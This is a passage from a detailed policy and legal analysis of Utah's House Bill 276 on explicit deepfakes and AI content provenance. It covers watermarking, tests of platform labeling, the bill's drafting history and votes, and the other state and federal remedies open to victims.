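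Provenance data can also reveal a person's identity. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS, in which a filmmaker sends reporters footage anonymously. Her editing software supports C2PA and prompted her for her name, email and country when she installed it. Utah's act reduces this risk by limiting "system provenance data" to information that can't reasonably be linked to a particular user. But the act also bans stripping a "digital signature", which it defines as identifying "the user or entity" behind the signed information. A platform that removed the filmmaker's signature to protect her could arguably violate that ban.

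### Watermarks in the pixels

An invisible watermark is a pattern that a generator adds by slightly changing many pixels across the picture. Viewers cannot see the pattern, but a detector can find it. Because it is part of the picture, it survives many of the changes that destroy a signed record. Google designed its SynthID watermark to withstand cropping and compression, and tells people to check for it by asking its Gemini chatbot (The Intercept, 2026). *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that SynthID's image version is more than 99 percent robust under common edits.

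Most watermarks hold far less information than a signed record, detectors can only estimate how likely it is that one is present, and a skilled attacker who knows how the system works can defeat any watermark. People also need the right detector, which often belongs to the company that made the watermark. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) adds that an attacker can, with difficulty, move a watermark from one picture to another, which could make a real photograph look AI-generated. It recommends watermarks for simple information, such as the fact that AI made a picture or a pointer to its Content Credentials.

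C2PA supports that combination. A generator can store a copy of the signed record in an online repository and hide the copy's identifier in the image's pixels. If a social network then discards the record, a program can read the identifier and retrieve the copy. C2PA makes this step optional, and Utah's act doesn't require it. The act defines provenance data broadly enough to include watermarks, but platforms have to detect only data that follows a widely adopted specification. A company's private watermark may not qualify, even though it is more likely to survive an upload.

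### What platforms do with the data now

Platforms have a poor record of keeping provenance data and labeling AI content. In 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI video with a provenance marker to eight social platforms. All eight stripped the marker, and only YouTube disclosed that the video was AI-generated, in a description that viewers had to open. In October 2025 Indicator reported that five platforms had labeled only 169 of the 516 AI posts it had made on them.

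The table shows how often platforms labeled AI files in two tests from 2026. Indicator ran one. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports the other, which was run on 21 September with 17 files from ten AI tools.

| Platform | Indicator | Rijsbosch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About 50% | 63% (5 of 8) |
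| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |

The two tests of Instagram are too different for their results to show progress. Indicator used only Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. It found that Meta's generator did not seem to add Content Credentials, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, and that the device used for the upload affected the result. The second test covered more tools but used only 17 files, so one file changes Instagram's score by about six percentage points.

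Rijsbosch and colleagues found detectable provenance signals in 15 of their 17 files, so the platforms, not the AI companies, were responsible for most of the missing labels. TikTok labeled neither OpenAI file, though both carried valid Content Credentials. All four platforms labeled every file from Google's Gemini.

When the researchers downloaded their posts again, most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own detection tools could read. TikTok consistently attached new data recording its own AI labels, YouTube sometimes did, and the other platforms largely did not.

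Utah's ban on stripping provenance data is aimed at platforms that remove it when they process uploads. A platform would likely argue that it has to resize and compress images. Keeping the old record is not enough, because its hash would no longer match the resized file. But the platform could add a new signed record that lists the original as the parent. TikTok already adds signed data after it processes a file, so other large platforms will find it hard to argue that this is technically infeasible.

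The act may change less about what users see in their feeds. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead the C2PA effort, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. From January the largest platforms will have to let Utah users inspect it, though they can still put it behind a link that few people open. Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 500 real posts, most of them on subjects such as war and elections. Only 33 percent of the deepfakes they identified on these sensitive subjects had a label from the platform.

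Platforms are still changing their systems. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July (The News International, *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling*, 2026). X was testing automatic detection in November (Hutchinson, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, 2026). Instagram gave creators more of the responsibility for labeling AI content in December (Hutchinson, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, 2026). Labels from creators won't satisfy Utah's act, which requires the platform to detect the data and make it available.

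### Fines, and California's stricter law

The division's director can fine a company up to $2,500 for each violation of Utah's provenance act. A court can impose a penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation of an administrative or court order. If the division sues, it can also ask a judge to make the company give up money it earned by breaking the act, with that money going to injured consumers.

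The act doesn't define what counts as one violation, which could matter far more than the size of the fine. A generator that supplied 10,000 unmarked pictures would risk $25 million in fines if each picture counts as a violation, but at most $912,500 for a full year if each day does.

TechInformed reports that violators of California's AI Transparency Act owe $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately. The state's attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can all sue. California passed the act in 2024, extended it to platforms and camera makers in 2025, and amended it again on 30 September 2026 with SB 1000, which took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the latest changes.

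| | Utah | California, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers covered | Over 1 million monthly visitors or users | Any size, if the public in California can use the system |
| Start date for AI developers | 1 January 2027 | August 2026 |
| Contents of the hidden disclosure | Time and date, plus a manufacturer's name or a digital signature | Developer, system and version, time and date, unique identifier, and whether AI created or altered the content |
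| Free tool for checking content | Not required | Required |
| Platforms covered | Over 2 million monthly users | Over 2 million monthly users, including file-sharing services |
| Start date for platforms | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Start date for cameras and phones | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2028 |
| Sites that offer AI models for download | No duty | Duty from 1 January 2027 |

California originally had the same one-million-user threshold for AI developers, but SB 1000 removed it. California also requires the hidden disclosure to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. Ordinary metadata is unlikely to meet that test, so developers will probably need watermarks as well. Utah has no such requirement, so a record that is lost in a screenshot can comply.

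According to Mayer Brown (2025), a download site in California may not knowingly offer an AI system that fails to add the required disclosures. Utah's act puts no such duty on download sites. California also has rules for companies that license AI systems from others, but Utah's legislature deleted a licensing duty from its bill.

Utah's rule for AI developers will probably change little, because a developer that serves both states is unlikely to build a weaker system for Utah. The two states' rules for platforms take effect on the same day, so it will be hard to attribute any improvement to either state's rule.

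### What the data can do for someone in a deepfake

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (June 2026) lists nonconsensual deepfake pornography first among the harms that synthetic content threatens. Provenance data can help with part of that harm. If an employer or school believes a fake nude is real, the woman shown could point to a signed record that AI created it. The same record could help her prove in court that the image is a digital forgery.

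A signature from the generator could also help the teacher in Provo identify whom to sue. She knew which service had made her picture only because her neighbor admitted using it. The signature would identify the company without a confession. It would not identify the neighbor, because the act does not require data about users, but the time and date might help her lawyer request the right account records. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) proposes hiding information about the user in every generated picture so that investigators can trace abuse. That would help more victims but also make every innocent user traceable.

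Most people shown in explicit deepfakes will probably find no record of where the image came from. Someone who runs an open-source model at home can turn off any marking. Many nudify services are likely to fall below Utah's threshold, as the undressing app from 2019 probably would have. A site that runs another company's model could also argue that it did not create, code or produce the system. The companies with the most durable watermarks, such as Google and OpenAI, prohibit explicit deepfakes. Grok is a partial exception, since Rijsbosch and colleagues found valid Content Credentials in its files.

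Even a fake that carries a record of its origin can lose that record as people share it. Indicator found that saving an AI video to a laptop, or cropping it, removed the metadata many services rely on. Someone who finds a fake of herself should check for the record on the platform and save it before the post comes down. A screenshot of the picture alone won't preserve the record. The record doesn't oblige the platform to remove the picture, so she still has to send a valid report.

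The camera rule could make things worse for some victims of leaked photographs. Today, a woman whose real intimate picture is circulating can say it is an AI fake, and many people will believe her. If her phone signed the picture, anyone with an intact copy could show that it probably came from a camera. Manufacturers may offer a way to turn the signature off, but she would have to know about it before she took the picture.

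## How the bill was changed before it passed, and who wanted what

House Bill 276 went through three main versions. Representative Ariel Defay introduced the first in January 2026 and proposed a substitute on 11 February. Senator Kirk Cullimore, the bill's Senate sponsor, proposed a second substitute on 4 March, and that text became law. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) also lists three smaller amendments. Most of the changes favored companies, and the largest came in the February substitute, before a committee first heard the bill.

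The table compares the three versions, using the texts that the Utah Legislature published.

| | January draft | February substitute | March substitute (enacted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed damages against a generator | $10,000 to $100,000 per violation | None | None |
| Fixed damages against a platform | $5,000 to $50,000 per violation | None | None |
| Platform's duty after a report | Disable access within 48 hours, investigate within seven days, then remove | Remove within 48 hours | Remove within 48 hours |
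| Further copies | Prevent reposting of "substantially similar" images | Reasonable efforts to remove identical copies | Reasonable efforts to remove identical copies |
| Platform that knows of an image without a report | Liable | Probably not liable | Probably not liable |
| Duty on companies that license out their AI | Yes | None | None |
| Safe harbor for generators | None | Yes, with a consent system | Yes, with a shortcut for generators that block intimate images |
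| Clause shifting the burden of proof to the generator | None | Yes | None |
| Must the fake look real? | No | No | Yes |
| Platforms covered | Most sites where users can interact with content | Federal definition | Federal definition |
| Start date | 6 May 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

### The February substitute

The fixed damages would have come on top of compensation for proven losses, punitive damages and legal fees. The teacher in Provo whose neighbor had a nude made from her staff photograph would have received at least $10,000 if she won, without having to put a dollar amount on her distress. The judge would have chosen an amount within the range after considering, among other things, how many images the company had distributed and how much money it made from the service. The Utah Legislature's February text contains neither range.

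Companies had a fair objection to the penalties in the January draft, which had no safe harbor for generators. A company whose good filter failed to protect 100 people would have owed them at least $1 million, the same minimum as a nudify site with 100 victims. A safe harbor alone would have resolved this objection by excusing the careful company while still making the nudify site pay. The February substitute added the safe harbor but also removed the fixed damages, which lowered the likely cost of a lawsuit even for companies that cannot qualify for the safe harbor.

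The change to the removal procedure is harder to judge. Under the January draft, a platform would have hidden a reported picture within 48 hours and then investigated whether the person shown had consented. It would have had to remove the picture permanently only if the report proved correct, which might have helped someone whose lawful post was falsely reported. The federal procedure that replaced it includes no such investigation. However, platforms would still have had to obey the federal rule, so it is unclear how often they could have restored a picture. The January draft also didn't require a signature on a report, so it would have accepted some reports that are now invalid because they are unsigned.

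Victims lost more from the change to the rule on copies. If someone reposted a cropped copy of the Logan student's picture, the January draft would have made the platform responsible for stopping it. Under the enacted law, she probably has to find the new post and report it. The January rule would have been difficult to follow, though, because it had no exception for reasonable mistakes, and software that catches every similar picture also catches innocent ones.

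The January draft also made a platform liable if it had "actual knowledge" of an image from any source, such as its own moderators. The February substitute deleted that rule, which gives platforms a good argument that a victim must send a report before she can sue. Her best answer is that the same substitute introduced a pleading rule for plaintiffs who "did not provide notice". That rule can't be left over from the January draft, which had no pleading rules. But the platforms' argument is still stronger, because the drafters removed an express ground for liability and are unlikely to have meant to restore it through a rule about what a complaint must contain.

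Under the provenance half of the January draft, an AI developer that licensed its system to another company would have had to make that company keep the system's ability to mark its output. If the developer learned that the company had disabled the marking, it would have had 96 hours to revoke the license. The February substitute removed these requirements and dropped file-sharing platforms from the list of services that must detect provenance data.

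The drafters made a smaller change to the consent rule. The January version required a generator to "verify" the identity of the person giving consent, but from February the bill required it only to "assure" that identity. Both wordings required "reasonable accuracy", so the new verb may make little practical difference. The bill's official summary still describes "obtaining and verifying consent".

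### From February to the final text

The House committee made one amendment on 12 February. The February substitute had declared that distributing an explicit deepfake without consent violates the depicted person's reasonable expectation of privacy, no matter who distributes it. The committee limited the declaration to distribution "by a generation service", according to its report in the records of the Utah House of Representatives (2026). Someone suing a classmate under ordinary privacy law might have cited the broader declaration.

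Defay proposed another amendment on the House floor on 20 February. It cut "digital editing tools, or other technological means" from the definition of a counterfeit intimate image (Utah Legislature, text of the amendment). The House passed the amended bill the same day (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). The bill no longer covered crude montages made by hand, but it still covered realistic ones, because its definition also included digital forgeries as defined in federal law.

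The third amendment concerned provenance data. Defay proposed it on the evening of 25 February, according to the Utah Legislature, and the Senate committee hearing the bill adopted it the next morning (Utah Senate, 2026). It exempted AI systems that a business uses only internally, which probably changed nothing, since the duty already applied only to publicly accessible systems. It also let platforms offer the provenance data alone for download, where the earlier text had called for a copy of the content with the data attached. This change mattered little too, because a download was only one of three ways platforms could let users inspect the data.

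Cullimore's substitute then narrowed the images that the bill covered. Until 4 March, the bill had its own definition of an intimate image, which included body parts under "less than an opaque covering", and it counted "partial nudity" as sexually explicit conduct. A victim could have argued that those words covered see-through clothing and many of the bikini pictures that Grok made. The substitute replaced them with the federal definitions, which require a fake to look real and to show uncovered body parts or sexual conduct, so the bill also stopped covering crude AI fakes.

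The federal definitions help companies and courts by giving them a single set of terms. Earlier drafts did not define "partial nudity," and a strict reading might have covered an edited picture of a shirtless man. The legislature could have fixed this with a clear definition of its own, as it already had in the state's criminal code.

The March text also added the shortcut for generators that block intimate images. Until then, a company that refused to make such images for anyone would still have had to build and maintain a consent-collection system it never intended to use in order to qualify for the February safe harbor.

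The last important change was to the burden of proof. Under the February text, once a victim had proved that a generator made and supplied a fake of her without her consent, the company had to show that it had followed its published policy. Cullimore's substitute dropped this clause. The safe harbor still protects only a company that "demonstrates" that it meets the conditions, so a company would have a weak argument that the victim must now prove it broke its policy. The deletion probably matters more at the start of a case. The clause would have helped the Provo teacher argue that she needed to show only the picture and her lack of consent in her complaint, because the company had to prove everything else.

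### The votes

The Better Utah Institute gives these totals.

| Date (2026) | Vote | Yes | No | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | House committee | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 20 February | House | 66 | 0 | 9 |
| 26 February | Senate committee | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 March | Senate | 23 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 March | House, accepting the Senate's changes | 66 | 0 | 9 |

Representative Leah Hansen cast the only no vote in the House committee. The minutes of the hearing, published by the Utah Legislature (2026), record no reason. Hansen voted against all six bills the committee approved that afternoon, including one on Olympic merchandise and one on rural jobs, so the vote probably had little to do with deepfakes. Hansen had supported the motions to adopt the February substitute and to amend it. Nobody voted no on the House floor eight days later, so Hansen either backed the bill or missed the vote.

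Three senators voted no. The published tallies give only the total, and none of the three appears to have explained the vote publicly. They may have objected to the whole idea, to one provision or to the speed of the process.

A complaint about the lack of time to read Cullimore's substitute would have been reasonable. The official copy is time-stamped 4:54 p.m. on 4 March, and the Utah Senate (2026) adopted and passed it that day. Senators therefore had at most about seven hours with the official text, though some may have seen earlier drafts. The House accepted it the next day. The rush may explain why the enacted law still defines "sexually explicit conduct", even though the March changes removed every use of the term.

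### Supporters and critics in Utah

During the House debate, Defay argued that explicit deepfakes can have "lifelong effects" on the people in them, Utah News Dispatch reported. She also wanted a bill that technology companies could accept. She told Utah Public Radio that she had worked with almost every large technology company operating in Utah and had tried to protect them from frivolous lawsuits. The February changes closely fit that aim, but the public record doesn't show which company asked for which change.

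The goal of preventing frivolous lawsuits justifies some of the changes better than others. Requiring complaints to contain specific facts is at least meant to separate weak claims from strong ones. Removing the fixed damages reduces what a victim can expect from a strong claim as much as from a weak one, so some victims with good cases but modest provable losses will probably decide not to sue.

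Zach Boyd, who directs the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, helped Defay present the bill at both committee hearings. Defay said Boyd's office had also worked on the bill with the industry. Because of this involvement, the office's support is not an independent assessment of the compromise.

Cullimore's main contribution was the March substitute. In the same session he sponsored a separate bill on defamation by deepfake. Utah News Dispatch reported his argument that a victim may be unable to put a dollar amount on the harm from a fake, which also applies to House Bill 276. Fixed damages are the usual legal solution to this problem, but his substitute didn't restore them.

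Margaret Woolley Bussey of the Department of Commerce and Christopher Bramwell, the state's chief privacy officer, spoke in favor of the bill at the Senate hearing on 26 February. Bussey's published argument was about provenance, the half of the bill that her department will enforce. The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note H.B. 276* (2026) put the ongoing net cost of the January draft at $114,000 a year, which might pay for one employee. That would leave little money for testing whether large platforms comply.

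The most detailed public criticism came from May Kennedy of the Abundance Institute, which favors regulation friendly to innovation. She agreed that deepfakes are harmful and deserve strong consequences, but objected that vague language creates uncertainty, a risk of lawsuits and higher costs, which small companies, unlike large ones, can't absorb.

Kennedy's charge of vagueness was strongest against the versions before March, which left "partial nudity" undefined. It still has some force because the enacted law leaves courts to decide what counts as "reasonable safeguards" or "prompt action". The complaint about small companies is also partly right. A court must consider a platform's size and resources when deciding whether it acted in good faith. The law's list of factors for generators doesn't mention size, although a court may consider other relevant factors. A court might therefore compare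 the filters of a start-up with five employees to those of much larger companies.

Her prediction that small companies will avoid Utah is less convincing. A start-up gains nothing by putting its office in Nevada if it still serves customers in Utah. To avoid the law, it would have to block Utah users, and most small image services would probably find it easier to block explicit images. The provenance duties for AI developers, which might cost more, apply only to large developers.

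Scott Stornetta, chief executive of SureMark Digital, a small company in Provo, disagreed with Kennedy. He called the bill "researched and thoughtful" and said its safe harbors were reasonable protection for legitimate businesses. He also said SureMark had chosen Utah for its headquarters partly because of the state's "forward-looking legal framework". His account is directly relevant to the claim that regulation drives small companies away, but SureMark is only one example, and not a typical one.

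SureMark sells identity verification, and the law could bring companies like it new customers, because a generator that makes intimate images with consent has to check who is giving that consent. Most small AI companies would be buying these checks, not selling them, so his experience is weak evidence about theirs. His commercial interest doesn't make his argument wrong, and the March shortcut probably reduced that interest, because a generator that blocks intimate images doesn't need to check anyone's identity.

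The minutes of the Senate hearing (Utah Legislature, 2026) list Stornetta as speaking "in favor of the bill" and nobody as speaking against it. They use the neutral phrase "to the bill" for Kennedy and for Nathan Trail, whom they identify as a vice president for state government affairs without naming his employer. The minutes of the House hearing list only Defay and Boyd as speaking on the bill. Neither document identifies any speaker as a victim or as a representative of a victims' group, although victims had the most to lose from the February changes.

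### The bill that the White House opposed

While House Bill 276 advanced, another Utah AI bill failed after the White House opposed it. House Bill 286, by Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican from Herriman, would have required large AI developers to publish plans for protecting children and the public, and to report safety incidents. It would also have protected employees who raised safety concerns. The Better Utah Institute (2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first offense and $3 million for later ones.

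A House committee approved Fiefia's bill 8–0 on 27 January, according to the bill tracker PRIA (2026), but on 5 February the House "circled" it, or put it on hold. The White House sent a letter strongly opposing the bill and, according to an Axios report that Utah News Dispatch cited, called it "unfixable". President Trump had already issued an executive order against state AI laws. The full House never voted on Fiefia's bill. It went back to the Rules Committee on 3 March, the day before the Senate passed House Bill 276, and died on 6 March.

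Fiefia had argued that the bill wouldn't interfere with how companies build AI, because it only required them to explain their safety plans and report incidents. House Speaker Mike Schultz was more sympathetic to the White House. He told reporters he could understand its concerns about states writing laws that touch on national security, and said the House would keep studying the proposal. ParentsRISE!, a group that includes parents who have lost children to online harms, called the bill "the bare minimum" and complained that the White House had offered no specific objections, legal arguments or amendments. If the group is right about that, Fiefia had no way to negotiate a compromise like the one Defay reached with the industry.

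There is no public sign that the White House objected to House Bill 276. One likely reason is that Trump had signed the federal law that the bill's removal rule copies, so attacking the rule would have been awkward for his administration. Another is that the deepfake half of the bill concerns a specific harm, while House Bill 286 regulated the companies that develop the most powerful systems. Utah News Dispatch reported that Republican leaders in the state oppose laws on how companies develop AI and fear that such laws would drive those companies abroad.

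House Bill 276's provenance rules require AI developers to build hidden disclosures into the content their systems produce, whether or not anyone misuses it. This arguably regulates product design more directly than requiring developers to publish a safety plan. But the disclosure requirement is narrower and more technical, and California had already imposed a stricter version on many of the same companies, so they had less reason to fight it in Utah.

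AI bills could also fail that session for reasons other than White House opposition. Fiefia's second bill, House Bill 438, would have required companion chatbots to remind children every hour that they weren't talking to a person. Schultz said the House would "for sure" move it forward, and the House passed it 68–1 on the same day as Defay's bill. Cullimore sponsored it in the Senate. On 5 March, the same day the House gave House Bill 276 its final approval, the Senate rejected the chatbot bill by 15 votes to 12, according to PRIA (2026).

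## Other laws against sexual deepfakes, in Utah and beyond

House Bill 276 regulates companies, so a victim has to use other laws to hold the person behind a fake responsible. Suppose that in February 2027 a 20-year-old student in Ogden learns that a classmate used a nudify site to turn her profile picture into a realistic nude, then posted it on a social network. She can use House Bill 276 against the site, and against the network if it ignores her report. She can also file a criminal complaint against the classmate and has at least one good civil claim against him, but both depend on his having shared the picture.

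### Prosecuting the classmate

The classmate probably committed a crime when he posted the picture. Utah had banned distributing counterfeit intimate images by 2022. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Pornographic Images Amendments* (2024), or House Bill 148, which Defay also sponsored, clarified that the ban covers computer-generated videos. The ban still applied only to a picture that someone had "edited, manipulated, or altered", which left some doubt about whether it covered pictures that AI creates from scratch. Senate Bill 66 added generated images the same year, according to MultiState, which tracks state policy.

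A prosecutor would have to prove that the classmate knowingly or intentionally distributed the picture without the student's consent, and that he made or supplied it without her knowledge and consent. Sending it to a single friend counts as distribution. The prosecutor would also have to prove that the classmate knew, or had reason to know, that the picture would distress or harm a reasonable person. The prosecutor would not have to prove that the student actually suffered, although Utah's separate crime of sharing real intimate images usually requires it.

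A first offense is a class A misdemeanor, punishable under Utah's general sentencing rules by up to 364 days in jail. A second conviction for a separate incident is a third-degree felony, punishable by up to five years in prison. The law has exceptions for images in a "lawful commercial setting", matters of public concern and constitutionally protected speech, but a fake nude of a student who is a private individual fits none of them well.

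The offense covers distributing a picture, not making one. If the classmate had made the fake and kept it on his phone, he would not have committed this crime. The criminal part of the federal Take It Down Act has the same gap. It punishes publishing a fake, with up to two years in prison if the fake shows an adult.

Threatening to share a sexual deepfake can be a crime in Utah even if the person making the threat never posts it. The Utah Legislature's *Sexual Extortion Amendments* (2025) expanded the crime of sexual extortion to include threats to distribute a counterfeit intimate image. An adult who demands money or real nudes in return for keeping a fake private therefore risks a felony conviction.

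The student can't make a prosecutor take her case, and a conviction wouldn't remove the picture from the network. She may therefore want to sue him herself.

### Suing the classmate

Senate Bill 310, the Utah Legislature's *Uniform Intimate Images Amendments* (2026), probably doesn't cover fakes. The law, in force since 6 May, lets people sue anyone who knowingly discloses their private intimate images without consent, or threatens to. A successful plaintiff can recover her losses or up to $10,000 from each defendant, whichever is greater. She can also recover punitive damages and any money the defendant made from the image. She has four years to sue after she discovers the disclosure, or should have discovered it.

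The act does not mention synthetic images. It requires a picture of the plaintiff's own uncovered body, or of the plaintiff in sexual conduct. The naked body in the fake is not the student's, though she could point out that the face is. The picture must also be "private", which usually means that someone created or obtained it when the plaintiff had a reasonable expectation of privacy. A fake made from a public profile picture would have trouble meeting that test. If the classmate had put the student's face on another woman's private nude photograph, that woman would have a better claim than the student, provided someone could recognize her and he knew it.

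Senate Bill 310 therefore mainly helps victims of leaked photographs, whom House Bill 276 leaves out.

Her best claim comes from Utah's law on the misuse of a person's identity. The Utah Legislature's *Unauthorized Artificial Intelligence Impersonation Amendments* (2025), or Senate Bill 271, extended that law to AI recreations of someone's appearance or voice from 7 May 2025. But the law covered these recreations only in uses such as advertising, fundraising and sales, and only if the content falsely suggested that the person was involved or approved. It also covered knowingly selling tools designed mainly for unauthorized commercial imitations. The classmate wasn't selling anything, so the 2025 version would not have helped her.

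The legislature removed that obstacle the next year. Under the Utah Legislature's *Identity Protection Modifications* (2026), or Senate Bill 256, a person abuses someone's identity if he shares a simulated picture of her knowing that she did not authorize it. He doesn't need a commercial purpose, and sharing it with one other person is enough. The student can ask a court for an order against him, proven damages, exemplary damages (extra money meant to punish) and legal fees. Like House Bill 276, the act sets no minimum award.

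Under the new rule, sharing a picture is not an abuse of identity if a conspicuous notice identifies it as a simulation. The classmate could apparently post the same nude with "AI-generated" written across it and owe her nothing under this law. That exception makes sense for a fake celebrity endorsement, which does harm by deceiving people, but it makes little sense for a fake nude.

The act is also unclear about people who repost the picture. Its definition of abuse covers anyone who knowingly distributes the picture without permission, but the right to sue covers only people who "caused the publication" or "published" the content. To cause publication, a person must prepare the content or have someone prepare it, and must also submit it. To publish the content, a person must provide the means of communicating it. Someone who only reposts the fake arguably does neither.

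Senate Bill 256 may give the student a second claim against the nudify site. It treats knowingly selling, licensing or distributing a tool as an abuse of identity if the tool's "intended primary purpose" is to make unauthorized content about people. The 2026 act dropped the earlier requirement of a commercial purpose. A site that delivers the finished picture to its customer has arguably published it, so the student could sue. The act protects online services from liability for content that "another person" provides, but the site made this picture itself.

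If that argument works, the student could avoid House Bill 276's heightened pleading standard and safe harbor, because Senate Bill 256 has neither. She would still have to show that she was unlikely to consent to the picture and that the site took no reasonable steps to get her consent. Both should be easy to show in her case. A site that sells only a downloadable program is harder to sue, since it publishes no picture. A general-purpose image generator also falls outside the rule on tools because most people use it for other things.

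The other half of Senate Bill 256 concerns defamation, which is a false statement that damages someone's reputation. If the classmate passed the fake off as a real photograph, the student could argue that he falsely told people she had posed nude. He can't defend himself by pointing out that software made the picture. If he labeled the picture as fake, her claim would be much weaker, because he would not have deceived anyone.

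Before suing for defamation, she must send the classmate a written notice that identifies the picture, gives its location and explains why it is false and defamatory. She must send it by certified mail or an electronic method that proves he received it. If he removes the picture within 10 days, she can recover only her actual damages. The law doesn't require him to remove it or make the social network liable. She doesn't need to send this notice before suing over the use of her identity, so deleting the picture quickly would not protect him from exemplary damages in that claim.

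The Salt Lake Tribune's *LDS Church-backed A.I. bill would make it easier to sue* (2026) reported on 3 March that Cullimore's bill would let people sue for defamation without proving a monetary loss. The final text has no such rule, so Utah's ordinary defamation law will determine what a plaintiff has to prove. The governor signed the bill on 26 March, according to BillSponsor's *Utah Senate Bill 256* (2026), two days after he signed House Bill 276.

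The table shows what each law offers the Ogden student.

| Law | Against whom | What it gives her | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, removal rule | The social network | Removal of the picture | 48 hours after a valid report |
| House Bill 276 | The nudify site, and the network if it ignores her report | Damages, legal fees and an order to destroy copies | She can sue the site at once and the network after 48 hours |
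| House Bill 148, with Senate Bill 66 | The classmate | A prosecution, with up to 364 days in jail for a first offense | When a state prosecutor acts |
| Take It Down Act, criminal part | The classmate | A prosecution, with up to two years in prison | When a federal prosecutor acts |
| Senate Bill 256, identity | The classmate and arguably the site | A court order, damages and possibly legal fees | She can sue at once |
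| Senate Bill 256, defamation | The classmate | Damages, if he passed the picture off as real | She must send a notice first, and he has 10 days to limit what he owes |
| Senate Bill 271, as passed in 2025 | Nobody | Nothing, because his use was not commercial | No claim |
| Senate Bill 310 | Probably nobody | Probably nothing, because the picture is fake | No claim |

The report to the network is the only quick remedy, so she should send it first. A lawsuit could take months or years, although a judge can sometimes issue an order early in the case. Her classmate may also have little money to pay damages. But she at least knows who he is, while the Logan student, whose fake came from a stranger, would have to identify that person before she could use any law that applies to individuals.

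### If the victim is under 18

Now suppose the student is 16 and attends a high school in Ogden. The same picture can then be child sexual abuse material, which is a crime in Utah to make or possess as well as to share. The classmate could face a felony charge even if he never showed the picture to anyone.

The Utah Legislature's *Child Sexual Abuse Material Amendments* (2026), or House Bill 289, reorganized these crimes. Defay also sponsored this bill, and the governor signed it on the same day as House Bill 276, according to Utah PTA's *HB0289* (2026). The act took wholly artificial children out of the main definition of child sexual abuse material and created separate crimes for them, although the parent-teacher association described it as expanding the definition to include AI-generated images. The main definition still covers a picture that someone has created or modified so that an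 identifiable minor appears in sexually explicit conduct, so it includes deepfakes of real children.

| Category under House Bill 289 | What the picture shows | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | A real minor, including an identifiable one in a fake | Felony under Utah's existing exploitation laws |
| "Apparent" child sexual abuse material | A realistic child who has prepubescent features or looks under 12, whether or not the child exists | Second-degree felony to possess or view; first-degree to make or share, or second-degree if the offender is under 18 |
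| "Obscene" child sexual abuse material | A minor in sexually explicit conduct, in any medium, if the picture is legally obscene | Second-degree felony to make, share or receive, or to possess with intent to share |

A realistic fake of a 16-year-old normally belongs in the first category, because she doesn't look under 12. If the victim were nine, prosecutors could also use the second category, where they don't have to prove that the child is real. In that category, the act counts each different picture of the same child as a separate offense, so someone with 50 pictures could face 50 charges. Under Utah's general sentencing rules, a second-degree felony carries one to 15 years in prison, and a first-degree felony usually carries five years to life.

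The classmate's lawyer might argue that a nude picture is not always "sexually explicit conduct". Utah's definition includes nudity shown "for the purpose of causing sexual arousal", and the classmate might claim he only wanted to embarrass her. A prosecutor could respond that the picture is a lascivious exhibition of her body, which would not require separate proof of that purpose. If the felony charge failed, the prosecutor could still charge him under the law on counterfeit intimate images. An adult who shares such an image of a child commits a third-degree felony, but a first offense by someone under 18 is a class A misdemeanor.

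A 16-year-old classmate would normally go to juvenile court, so adult prison terms are a poor guide to what would happen to him. House Bill 289 also gives someone charged with possessing "apparent" material a defense if he is no more than two years older than the child shown and deletes every copy when the police ask, unless the picture depicts a sexual offense such as rape. The defense does not cover making or sharing the material.

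The adult student can safely take a screenshot of the post, but a copy of a sexual image of a child may be illegal to possess, so the child's parents are better off recording the post's address, the username and the time, and asking the police how to preserve the picture. Under Senate Bill 256, a minor's legal guardian decides whether to authorize the use of her identity, so the classmate couldn't defeat a claim under that law by saying she had agreed.

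### What other states do

More than 40 US states have a criminal or civil law against at least some sexual deepfakes. The exact number depends on which laws one counts, since some protect only children. Most of these laws target the person who shares the deepfake, and far fewer states regulate platforms or the tools used to make deepfakes. The table divides the laws into four types, although one law can belong to several.

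| Type of law | Recent example | Closest Utah law |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | South Carolina made it a crime in 2025 to share a "digitally forged intimate image" without consent | House Bill 148 and Senate Bill 66 |
| Right to sue | California raised its maximum fixed award to $250,000 in 2025 and let victims sue companies that knowingly help distribute the images | House Bill 276 and Senate Bill 256 |
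| Removal duty for platforms | Florida's 2025 "Brooke's Law" requires removal within 48 hours of a valid request | House Bill 276 |
| Ban on tools | Minnesota has banned nudification services, and its ban faces a court challenge | House Bill 276's consent rule, and Senate Bill 256's rule on tools |

House Bill 276 requires platforms to remove explicit deepfakes and gives victims a right to sue. Its consent rule nearly bans ordinary nudify sites but leaves consensual images legal. The main difference from Florida's law is that Utah relies on victims to enforce the removal duty by suing, while Florida treats a platform's failure to remove an image as an unfair business practice, which state officials can pursue.

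### The DEFIANCE Act

The U.S. Congress' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* (2026) would let people sue in federal court over explicit deepfakes of themselves. That right would be much more valuable to the Ogden student than anything Utah offers against her classmate. The Senate passed the bill on 13 January 2026. The House had not voted on it by 2 December, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a page that tracks what members of Congress have said about the bill.

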